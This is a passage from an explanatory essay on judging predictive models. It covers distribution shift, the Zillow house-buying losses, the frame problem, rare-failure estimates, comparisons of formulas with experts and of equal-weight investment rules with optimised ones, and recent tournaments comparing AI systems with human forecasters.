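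The warning sign is a case stronger or stranger than anything in the data, with nothing similar elsewhere for the model to learn from. Software can flag some such cases automatically. A buyer can also ask the developer to run a small version of the cyclone experiment by withholding the most extreme past cases, retraining the model and testing it on them. If the errors nearly all fall on one side and grow with the severity of the case, there is probably a cap on the severity the model can predict.

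### People who react to the model

People, unlike storms, change what they do in response to forecasts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected to the models governments used to compare policies because they relied on patterns in past behaviour, which a new policy would give people reason to change. An automated system can also give people reason to behave differently, especially when it makes offers they are free to refuse.

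Suppose a company's model values 100 houses, each really worth $300,000. Its valuations are $20,000 too high for half of them and $20,000 too low for the rest. The company offers each owner the model's valuation. All 50 owners with a generous offer accept, along with 10 of the others, who want a quick sale. The company has bought 60 houses and overpaid by about $13,300 on average. Its tests correctly showed an average error of zero across all 100 houses, but the owners had information about their houses that the model lacked, and they decided which offers to accept, so most of the houses the company bought were overvalued.

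Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell. In February 2021 it started using its published automated valuation as an opening cash offer for some homes. In November it announced it would close the house-buying business. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in its third-quarter results because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240–265 million on purchases still to come.

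The model's part in this was to forecast what a house would sell for three to six months later. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that these forecasts had been wrong in both directions by much more than the company had thought possible. Zillow's result per house swung from a gain of about 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5–7% in the fourth. The pandemic had first frozen the housing market and then sent prices up at an unprecedented rate, so this was partly distribution shift. Zillow did not estimate the effect of owners choosing which of its offers to accept. The example of the 100 houses shows why such a business should expect this effect, but not that it caused Zillow's to fail.

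Management decided how much money to risk on the forecast. Zillow bought 3,805 houses in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032. The second-quarter gain should have been a warning, because underestimating prices by 5% is as large an error as overestimating them by 5%. Zillow bought houses faster than it could repair them, and in October the backlog led it to stop signing new contracts for the rest of the year. The longer a house waits for repairs, the further ahead its sale price must be forecast. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had raised offers above the model's figures to attract more sellers. If they did, the resulting overpayments were not the model's error. A better forecast would have reduced the loss, but so would buying a tenth as many houses until the forecasts had proved accurate in both a rising and a slowing market.

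A gap between the system's accuracy on all cases and its accuracy on cases where someone accepted its decision is a warning sign. Zillow could check for this gap by comparing its errors on houses it bought with its errors on houses whose owners refused its offer and later sold to someone else. For a fraud filter or a benefits test, a sudden cluster of applications just inside the cut-off is a similar sign.

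### Outcomes missing from the list

The frame problem is the difficulty of deciding what to take into account. It began in the 1960s as a technical puzzle about how to tell a computer which facts an action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later explained the broader version with a story about robots. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the battery out on a wagon, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot has not considered that the bomb would come along. Its designers build another robot to work out every consequence of its actions. The bomb goes off while this one is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers need a robot that ignores what is irrelevant, but it would already have to understand the situation to know what is irrelevant.

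A model's builders decide in advance which possibilities it considers, and its stated uncertainty covers only those. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, an essay whose prose a language model generated under his direction, points out that the error bars do not reflect an omitted possibility at all. He uses the old example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. Its confidence that it will be fed again rises with each feeding and is highest on the day the farmer kills it. Better statistics on the same observations would not help, but someone who had seen another farm would know at once that the turkey would be killed. Fauriat therefore holds that new possibilities have to come from outside the model, through other people or through exploration.

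Two rough gauges can still show how much may be missing. The first applies when a system has a clean record. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a system with no failures in 3,000 trials has a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Trials that repeat nearly the same case provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

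The second gauge uses a log of incidents that people have sorted by type. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Suppose a log holds 1,000 incidents, and 40 of them are each the only one of their type. If one incident is removed at random, the chance that no others of its type remain in the log is 40 in 1,000. The next incident is in much the same position as the one removed, so about 4% of future incidents will be of a new type. At 50 incidents a year, that is about two a year.

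This Good-Turing estimate depends on how finely people sort the incidents, because narrower types leave more types with only one incident. It covers how often new types of incident will occur, not how severe they will be. If every type in the log appears more than once, the estimate is zero, but the list of types may still be incomplete.

Both gauges assume that the future resembles the record. After a turkey has been fed daily for 1,000 days, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the daily chance of a missed feed, but that limit is no help if the farmer's plans change. The gauges are also useless against an attacker who looks for whatever the defenders have not listed. Where conditions are stable and one-off incidents keep appearing at a steady rate as the log grows, asking people from other organisations how the system might fail is probably worth more than refining the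 probabilities of failures already listed.

### Faulty reasoning behind the numbers

In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. No margin of error calculated on that assumption could have accounted for the energy the lithium added.

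Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss how to allow for such mistakes when an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The argument may rest on a bad theory, on a structural model error or on a slip in the calculation. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

P(X|A) is the model's estimate of the probability of the disaster. P(X|not A) is the probability one would give the disaster after learning that the argument was unsound. An unsound argument does not make the disaster certain, since its conclusion may still be true.

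Suppose a model's estimate of the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, but the argument behind it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. If the argument is unsound, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The sound case contributes 0.999 in a billion to the total risk, and the unsound case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the engineers improved the model until its estimate fell to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

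The added numbers are themselves guesses, and the total is very sensitive to them. If the chance of an unsound argument is anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the chance of the disaster in that case is anywhere from one in a million to 1 in 100, the total runs from about one in a billion to 1 in 10,000. This range can't replace the model's figure. But leaving out the second term also relies on a guess, that the term is negligible, which few people would want to defend if they had written it down.

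A more serious worry is that the formula can make any far-fetched danger seem credible. Anyone can say that the reassuring argument might be wrong and then choose a large number for P(X|not A), so that number needs its own evidence. For instance, cosmic rays have been striking planets and stars for billions of years at higher energies than particle colliders produce, without destroying them. This limits the danger from colliders even if the physicists' theory is mistaken. Alarming forecasts can also be wrong, and allowing for that will usually lower a probability near 100%. The formula is also still subject to the frame problem, because people have to estimate the chance of error from the kinds of error they already know.

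The formula is most useful for showing where more work would help. Adding a second argument that rests on different assumptions, and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, would cut the chance that both are unsound to one in a million, if their errors are independent. The total would then be about two in a billion. Two teams that share a textbook and a dataset are not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but it would still be greater than any gain from making the first model more precise.

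The warning sign is a reported probability far below the error rate of the people and methods that produced it. Whether this matters depends on the decision. If the system may act whenever the risk is below 1 in 10,000, it makes the same choice at 1 in a million as at 1 in a billion. If the limit is 1 in 10 million, a single unchecked argument cannot show that the risk is below it, however small a probability the argument gives.

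## Comparing complex models, simple rules and experts on past decisions

A model that fits its situation may still produce no better decisions than an experienced person, or than a simple rule anyone could apply by hand. Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the 1950s, and economists and sociologists have compared complex models with simple ones. Their results suggest which method is likely to do best in a given situation, but only a trial on the decision itself can confirm it.

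### Running a fair comparison

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether software or its doctors better predict which emergency patients will need intensive care within a day. It takes 500 past patients that neither has seen and gives both the same notes, cut off at arrival. It records both sets of predictions before anyone looks up what happened. It also scores a simple baseline, such as adding up how far each patient's pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure are from normal. Without the baseline, the hospital could buy an expensive system that beats its doctors and never learn that adding up three measurements predicts just as well.

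Giving a model and a doctor the same notes shows which of them combines that information better. But a doctor at the bedside also sees the patient, so the hospital needs a second comparison in which each has the information it would have in practice. The American psychologist Paul Meehl illustrated why outside information matters with a well-known example. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

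The outcomes also need careful interpretation, because a prediction can change what happens. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a waiter who expects some customers to tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets the small tip he expected. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, and so gave them the disease. The opposite could happen with the hospital's software. If doctors treat the patients it flags and keep them out of intensive care, its correct warnings will look like false alarms.

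### Formulas against experts

In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 such studies, most of them from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and clinicians did better in only 8. When the two are equally accurate, an organisation will usually find the formula cheaper and easier to check.

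To find out how good a formula has to be to beat experts, Dawes compared several ways of predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate graduate students. He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line match and 0 for no straight-line relation. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' later ratings. A regression, which finds the weights that best fit past data, reached 0.38 on new students using their test scores, college grades and the selectivity of their college. When Dawes instead put the three measures on a common scale and added them up, the correlation was 0.48.

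The committee's score is weak evidence by itself. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students, and a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The sample also included only students the committee had chosen to admit. But Dawes reports other studies with similar results.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
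|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, with Illinois students as judges (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, with Oregon students as judges (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors (111 students, 3 measures) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

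Few clinicians in the psychiatric study beat the models even when judged individually rather than on average. Of the 29 clinicians, 5 beat the model with equal weights and none beat the model with fitted weights.

To build the imitations, researchers fitted a formula to each judge's own predictions and then used the formula in the judge's place. The formula did better than the clinician it imitated for 26 of the 29 clinicians. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to human inconsistency. People often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice, because of tiredness, mood or whatever they have just been looking at, while a formula applies the same weights every time.

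Dawes found that the imitations' advantage came almost entirely from their consistency. He tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each measure should count for or against, and on average they did about as well as the imitations. The judges evidently knew the direction of each measure's effect but little about how much weight it should get. Exact weights often matter less than one would expect. If X and Y are unrelated measures on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.8. If X and Y tend to rise together, as test scores and grades do, the correlation is even higher.

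Experts are still needed. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

Equal weights can help even when there is no measured outcome to fit weights to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and their critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure, and the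 city adopted it.

The one published exception to the success of the imitations was a study of loan officers predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and formulas imitating them about 72%. When another researcher rescaled the financial data, most of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. Dawes points out that predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time. But he chose that ratio after the outcomes were known, so its success is less persuasive than that of a rule chosen in advance.

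The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from research of this kind that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and rely on a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to use. This is reasonable advice, but only when someone has tested the formula on similar cases. Most of the research also concerns repeated predictions about people, based on information that is easy to quantify.

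### When to trust an expert's intuition

Gary Klein had studied commanders of fire crews, who seemed to make good decisions without comparing options. They usually thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it or moved on to another only if they saw a problem. By contrast, when Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. The two men spent several years trying to explain the difference.

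Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and neonatal care meet the first condition. Nurses in a neonatal unit could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them found a set of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature. Share prices offer no such cues, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed its price up.

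Regularity does not require certainty. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best moves reliably improve the odds.

Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Their evidence is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which followed the forecasts of 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Their long-term forecasts were no better than attentive newspaper readers' forecasts or simple extrapolations of past trends. Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible. As an example, they ask whether anyone could know what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

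Experts may fail because the environment has no regularities to learn or because they have not learnt them, and we cannot tell which from their failure alone. If a formula predicts new cases better than chance, the environment has some regularity, even if people have missed it. How far ahead they forecast also matters. In Tetlock's later tournaments, most questions were settled within about a year, and some people were consistently more accurate than others. Researchers now use similar tournaments to compare language models with human forecasters.

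The two conditions are a better test of an expert's intuition than her confidence, because a wrong intuition can feel exactly like a right one. An expert may also be skilled at only part of her job. Auditors may be expert at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and a financial analyst may understand a firm's business without being able to tell whether its shares are cheap. Trust in an expert's judgement should therefore depend on how often she has made that particular kind of judgement and soon found out whether she was right, which may have happened very few times even in a twenty-year career.

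Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do better than people when outcomes are either very hard or very easy to predict. Where cues are weak, a formula can find faint patterns and apply them consistently. Where nearly everything is predictable, as on an airport shuttle train, people fail mainly because their attention lapses. In between, a practised expert can often match a formula.

Using a formula also requires confidence that the list of inputs is adequate, a reliable measure of the outcome, and a body of similar past cases. The benefit must justify the cost, and conditions must be unlikely to change enough to make the formula obsolete. Even when these requirements are met, Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising the formula, because it may take a person to notice that conditions have changed.

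### Why a simple rule can beat a complex one

Statisticians divide a prediction's average squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's average prediction is from the truth, taken over all the sets of past data it might have learnt from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one set to another. Noise is the variation that nobody could predict from the available inputs. Complex methods usually have less bias than simple ones, because they can fit finer patterns, but more variance, because they also fit chance patterns in the data.

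Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay. The true average is 5 days in half its wards and 7 days in the other half. Within each ward, stays vary around the average with a standard deviation of 4 days, or a variance of 16. A simple rule predicts 6 days for everyone, which is one day off the true average in every ward. The rule is estimated from the whole hospital's data, so the variance of its prediction is close to zero. Adding the squared bias, the variance of the prediction and the variance of stays gives an expected squared error of about 1 + 0 + 16 = 17.

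A more complex rule predicts each ward's own average over its last n patients. This rule has no bias, but an average of n patients has a variance of 16/n, so the error is 0 + 16/n + 16. With 4 past patients per ward, the error is 20, and the simple rule is more accurate even though it wrongly assumes that all wards are alike. With 16 patients, the two rules are equally accurate. With 100, the complex rule's error is 16.16, and it is more accurate than the simple rule. No amount of data will bring the error below 16 unless someone finds a new input that helps explain why patients in the same ward stay for different lengths of time.

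According to Dawes, equal weights tend to do better than fitted ones when there are fewer than 15 to 20 past cases per input. Three of the four rows in the table of his studies fit this pattern. The psychiatric study had 78 patients for each test score, and fitted weights did clearly better. The two studies of first-year grades had nine students per measure, and equal weights did slightly better. The threshold is only a rough guide, though, because the study of professors' ratings fits it less well. That study had 37 students per measure, or about 18 in the half of the sample that Dawes used to fit the weights, yet equal weights did much better.

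### Dividing money equally

Investment is a harder test because the data are noisy and the complex method has strong theory behind it. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz derived the best way to divide money among investments for someone who cares only about the average return and how much returns vary. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 models of this kind, including many designed to cope with estimation errors, with 1/N, which divides the money equally among all N assets. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N across the seven datasets they used.

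Each month, according to the paper's 2006 draft, *1/N*, the researchers estimated a model's inputs from the previous 120 months of data, chose a portfolio and recorded its return in the following month. They scored each method by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. For a set of American industry sectors, Markowitz's method scored 0.08 and equal division scored 0.19. Markowitz's method would have scored 0.38 if the portfolio had been chosen with hindsight, using data from the whole period.

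An example from the draft shows how the optimiser can go so wrong. Two assets both have a true average return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. Now suppose that someone estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%. For two assets with equal standard deviations, estimated returns m₁ and m₂ and correlation c, Markowitz's rule gives the first asset the share

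(m₁ − c · m₂) / ((1 − c) · (m₁ + m₂)) = (9 − 0.99 × 8) / (0.01 × 17) = 6.35

The rule therefore puts 635% of the investor's money into the first asset. It funds this by short-selling an amount of the second worth 535% of that money, which means borrowing the asset, selling it and having to return it later. In the optimiser's calculation, the one-point error appears as a nearly riskless opportunity. The true average return is still 8%, but the standard deviation rises from 20% to about 26%.

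DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that Markowitz's original method would need more than 3,000 months of data (about 250 years) for 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (about 500 years) for 50, before it could be expected to beat equal division. The calculation used figures typical of the American stock market. Investors typically use 5 or 10 years. In simulations, the versions designed to handle estimation error also needed very long records.

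Most of the trouble came from estimating average returns. One of the best models did not use them. It selected the portfolio whose returns varied least, without short selling. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in four of the six datasets for which the draft reports results, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. DeMiguel and colleagues expect optimisation to beat equal division when there is a long record, when the best possible portfolio is much better than an equal one, and when there are few assets, because each asset adds more quantities to estimate. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) gives a reason to optimise over fewer assets. In theory a wider choice can only help an investor, but in practice the extra estimates can make the results worse.

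The result has held up reasonably well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data covering the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, and found the same result. However, most of the assets in the original study were themselves portfolios, such as whole industries or national markets, so they were already largely diversified before the money was divided equally among them.

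### Predicting children's lives and bank failures

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers gave them the age-15 outcomes for half the families and kept back others for scoring, so nobody could tune a model to the final test.

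The organisers' baseline was a regression with four variables, three describing the mother at the child's birth and one taken from the age-nine data. The best entries were only slightly more accurate. Their squared error was about 20% lower than that from predicting the average for every child for grades and hardship, and about 5% lower for the other four outcomes. High variance is one likely reason, because the teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables as families. Noise is another likely reason, because some of what shapes a teenager's life happens after the data were collected or is missing from the survey. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* and concluded that people should expect such unpredictability even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

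Newer methods have done better on other data. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a network similar to a language model on Danish national registers covering millions of people. It predicted early death more accurately than the standard methods they compared it with. This problem was easier than the Challenge because there were far more cases and health records bear directly on death, so the result does not show that the same network would have won the Challenge.

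Bank regulators face a similar choice between simple and complex measures. A bank's capital absorbs its losses. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, while the risk-weighted ratio gives less weight to assets that seem safe. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, and the rules count those assets at a fifth of their value. Its risk-weighted ratio is 5/20, or 25%, which looks very strong. Its leverage ratio is 5%, which shows that a 5% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the capital.

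*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), a Bank of England paper, compared simple and complex indicators of bank failure, using pre-2008 crisis data on 116 large banks from around the world. The simple indicators often predicted failure better. To combine several indicators, the researchers also built a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that can stop after any answer. It predicted failure about as well as a standard regression and was easier to explain.

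All these banks went through the same crisis, so they provide much less evidence than 116 independent cases. Banks also had less reason to game the leverage ratio than they would if it were the main rule. They had good reason to buy assets that regulators gave low weights, and if the leverage ratio were the only limit, they would have a reason to buy the riskiest assets it allowed.

### Favourable examples on both sides

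The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a co-author of the Bank of England paper, has written that an investor choosing among 50 funds would need about 500 years of data before optimisation beat dividing the money equally. Collins qualifies this figure in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. It applies to Markowitz's original method, which makes no allowance for estimation error, and it depends on how much better the best portfolio is assumed to be.

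Supporters of complex models can choose favourable examples too. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li examines 13 optimising rules that other researchers had claimed beat equal division under various conditions. Success on a few datasets may only reflect which datasets someone picked, so Li tests all the rules on many datasets and combines the results. A buyer can similarly ask a vendor for the results on every dataset the vendor tried, including those where the product lost.

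Complex models predict better than simple rules when they have plenty of data from stable conditions. AI weather models have done well partly because they have decades of global records to learn from and the laws of physics do not change. To find out whether a complex model has enough data to beat the simple rule on a particular decision, the buyer can train it on a quarter of the earlier cases, then half, then all of them, and test it each time on the same later cases. If its error is still above the simple rule's but falling steadily, more data may help, but if the error has levelled off above the simple rule's, more data of the same kind probably won't.

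The table suggests which method to try first, provided that the conditions behind the past cases still hold.

| Conditions | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Many past cases per input and well-measured outcomes | Complex model, with a simple rule as the baseline |
| Few past cases per input, but experts know which way each input points | Equal weights or a short rule |
| Weak cues, and feedback that is slow or unclear | Formula, with modest expectations |
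| Reliable cues that are hard to put into numbers, and quick feedback | Expert with long practice at this exact task |
| Highly predictable, repetitive work | Automation, with people supervising it |
| No method beats the historical average on new cases | Historical average, and a plan that can tolerate large errors |

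## Testing whether AI systems can exercise judgement

Comparisons of formulas with experts begin after someone has decided what to predict and what to measure. Critics of AI often say that judgement lies in those earlier decisions and that no machine can make them. Their arguments are mostly philosophical, but they imply that machines will fail at certain tasks, and researchers have now tested machines on some of them.

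### The case that machines calculate but cannot judge

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", and grants that they may do it far better than people. He thinks judgement also requires a commitment to the world itself, not only to a description of it. Someone exercising judgement cares whether the description is right and gives it up if it isn't. For example, if a monitor shows no heartbeat but the patient is talking, a nurse will check the cable. If Cantwell Smith is right, machines should do badly in cases like this, where the input is wrong. A defender of his view could still say that a machine that did check the cable was only reckoning, but that claim would be about what a machine is, or whether anyone can hold it responsible, and no record of its decisions could refute it.

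Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that a language model learns from what people have already written, so its answers reflect what most past evidence and opinion supports. People, they argue, can form a theory that the evidence seems to contradict and then run experiments to test it. One of their examples is powered flight, which many experts thought impossible or very distant until shortly before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The brothers had split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and worked on each. If they are right about language models, we should expect the models to miss turning points and to be poor at working out the effects of actions that nobody has tried.

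In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (2022) argue on mathematical grounds that machines cannot match human intelligence. A computer can run only what mathematics can describe, and they hold that no equations describe minds, conversations and societies well enough, because the parts and rules of these complex systems keep changing. Their argument suggests that machines will stay below the human level at tasks that depend on such systems, however much data they learn from. Its weak step is inferring inadequate performance from the lack of an adequate model. People manage in their own societies without an adequate model of them, and AI weather models forecast a complex system well using rules that nobody wrote down.

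In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) apply Knight's idea of unmeasurable uncertainty to entrepreneurs. They divide it into four linked problems: actor ignorance (founders lack relevant knowledge), practical indeterminism (the present does not settle the future in any way founders can use), agentic novelty (people invent new things) and competitive recursion (rivals react to one another's moves). They argue that parts of these problems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach the result faster than events unfold. AI should therefore be of limited use in predicting how new ventures will do.

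In *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, a published commentary on that article, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) argue that the concept of Knightian uncertainty needs another look. The concept makes it hard to test the claim that machines cannot cope with such uncertainty. If a machine forecasts well in a setting that people considered Knightian, either the claim is wrong or the setting was never Knightian. Always drawing the second conclusion makes the claim irrefutable, so critics should say in advance which tasks they expect machines to fail.

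### Ranking new ventures

Entrepreneurship has since provided a fairly clean test. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to rank 30 American technology projects by how much they would raise on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website where people pledge money over several weeks. The projects were still raising money, and all had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

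The language models and the people worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the project's name and the amount raised so far. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, and its 870 answers gave a ranking. The researchers divided the same 870 comparisons among 346 people with management experience and built one ranking from their answers. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, so that they could not use AI.

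| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could be luck, so neither the managers nor the weakest investor clearly beat guessing. The best model's lead over the best investor is also uncertain (p = 0.063), and its score is probably partly luck because it was the highest of 19. Several GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on a single entry, but they ranked the projects too similarly to count as independent evidence.

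The comparison was also not fully equal, even though the models and the people read the same summaries. Each model wrote an analysis before every one of its 870 choices, while each investor sorted 30 sheets of paper once. The managers' ranking pooled quick answers from hundreds of people, each of whom saw only six projects. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from thoroughness rather than skill at reading a business plan, and the experiment does not separate the two. This may not matter to a buyer, since a model can be thorough at little cost.

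Combined forecasts, including those that combined people's forecasts with models', did not beat the best model's. Nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best, which weakens this result as an argument against human–AI teams. Anthropic's Claude models did well on common benchmarks but ranked near the bottom of the language models here, and Google's smallest Gemma model did better than its largest. An investor who picked a model by its general reputation could have done much worse than 0.74.

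The result counts against the strong claim that new ventures are beyond machine prediction. It is weaker evidence about agentic novelty, because the founders had already had the ideas. The predicted outcome was also fundraising over a few weeks, which gives rivals little time to respond.

### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

Tournaments cover a much wider range of events. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Software generates its "dataset" questions from templates, using series such as economic statistics and share prices. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters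 in accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

"Indistinguishable" means only that the data do not show a difference, and there may still be one. The larger problem is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute compares the two groups by a statistical extrapolation that it acknowledges grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a race against people who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

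Market questions have a further weakness, because forecasters see the market's own price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants did worse than the price they saw, and that none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, reliably did better after correcting for the number of forecasters tested (527). If the calculation is right, matching superforecasters on these questions may take little more than knowing when to use a good market price as the forecast.

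The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same new questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. The head-to-head score is zero if the teams did equally well and negative if the professionals did better.

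| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring figure comes from 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring. The choice of bot matters a great deal. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, about as badly as the best bots had done two years earlier.

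In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the questions cover only about the next four months. One AI company produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, whereas a team of superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

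In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a professional forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes that he now thinks tacit knowledge matters less to forecasting than he once believed. Tacit knowledge is the feel for how things tend to go that comes from living among other people, so it might be expected to give people an advantage over AI systems. But people often rely on it because proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do the analysis, and in one case it read election results in Amharic from official documents in Ethiopia.

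### What a scored question leaves out

All these contests use questions that someone else has written, with a fixed set of possible answers and a set scoring date. The results refute the claim that forecasts of this kind need a human, but they do not show whether a system would have asked the right question. In the river crossing, the planner had not thought to ask whether the boat might leak, so no tournament would have rewarded a forecaster for mentioning it.

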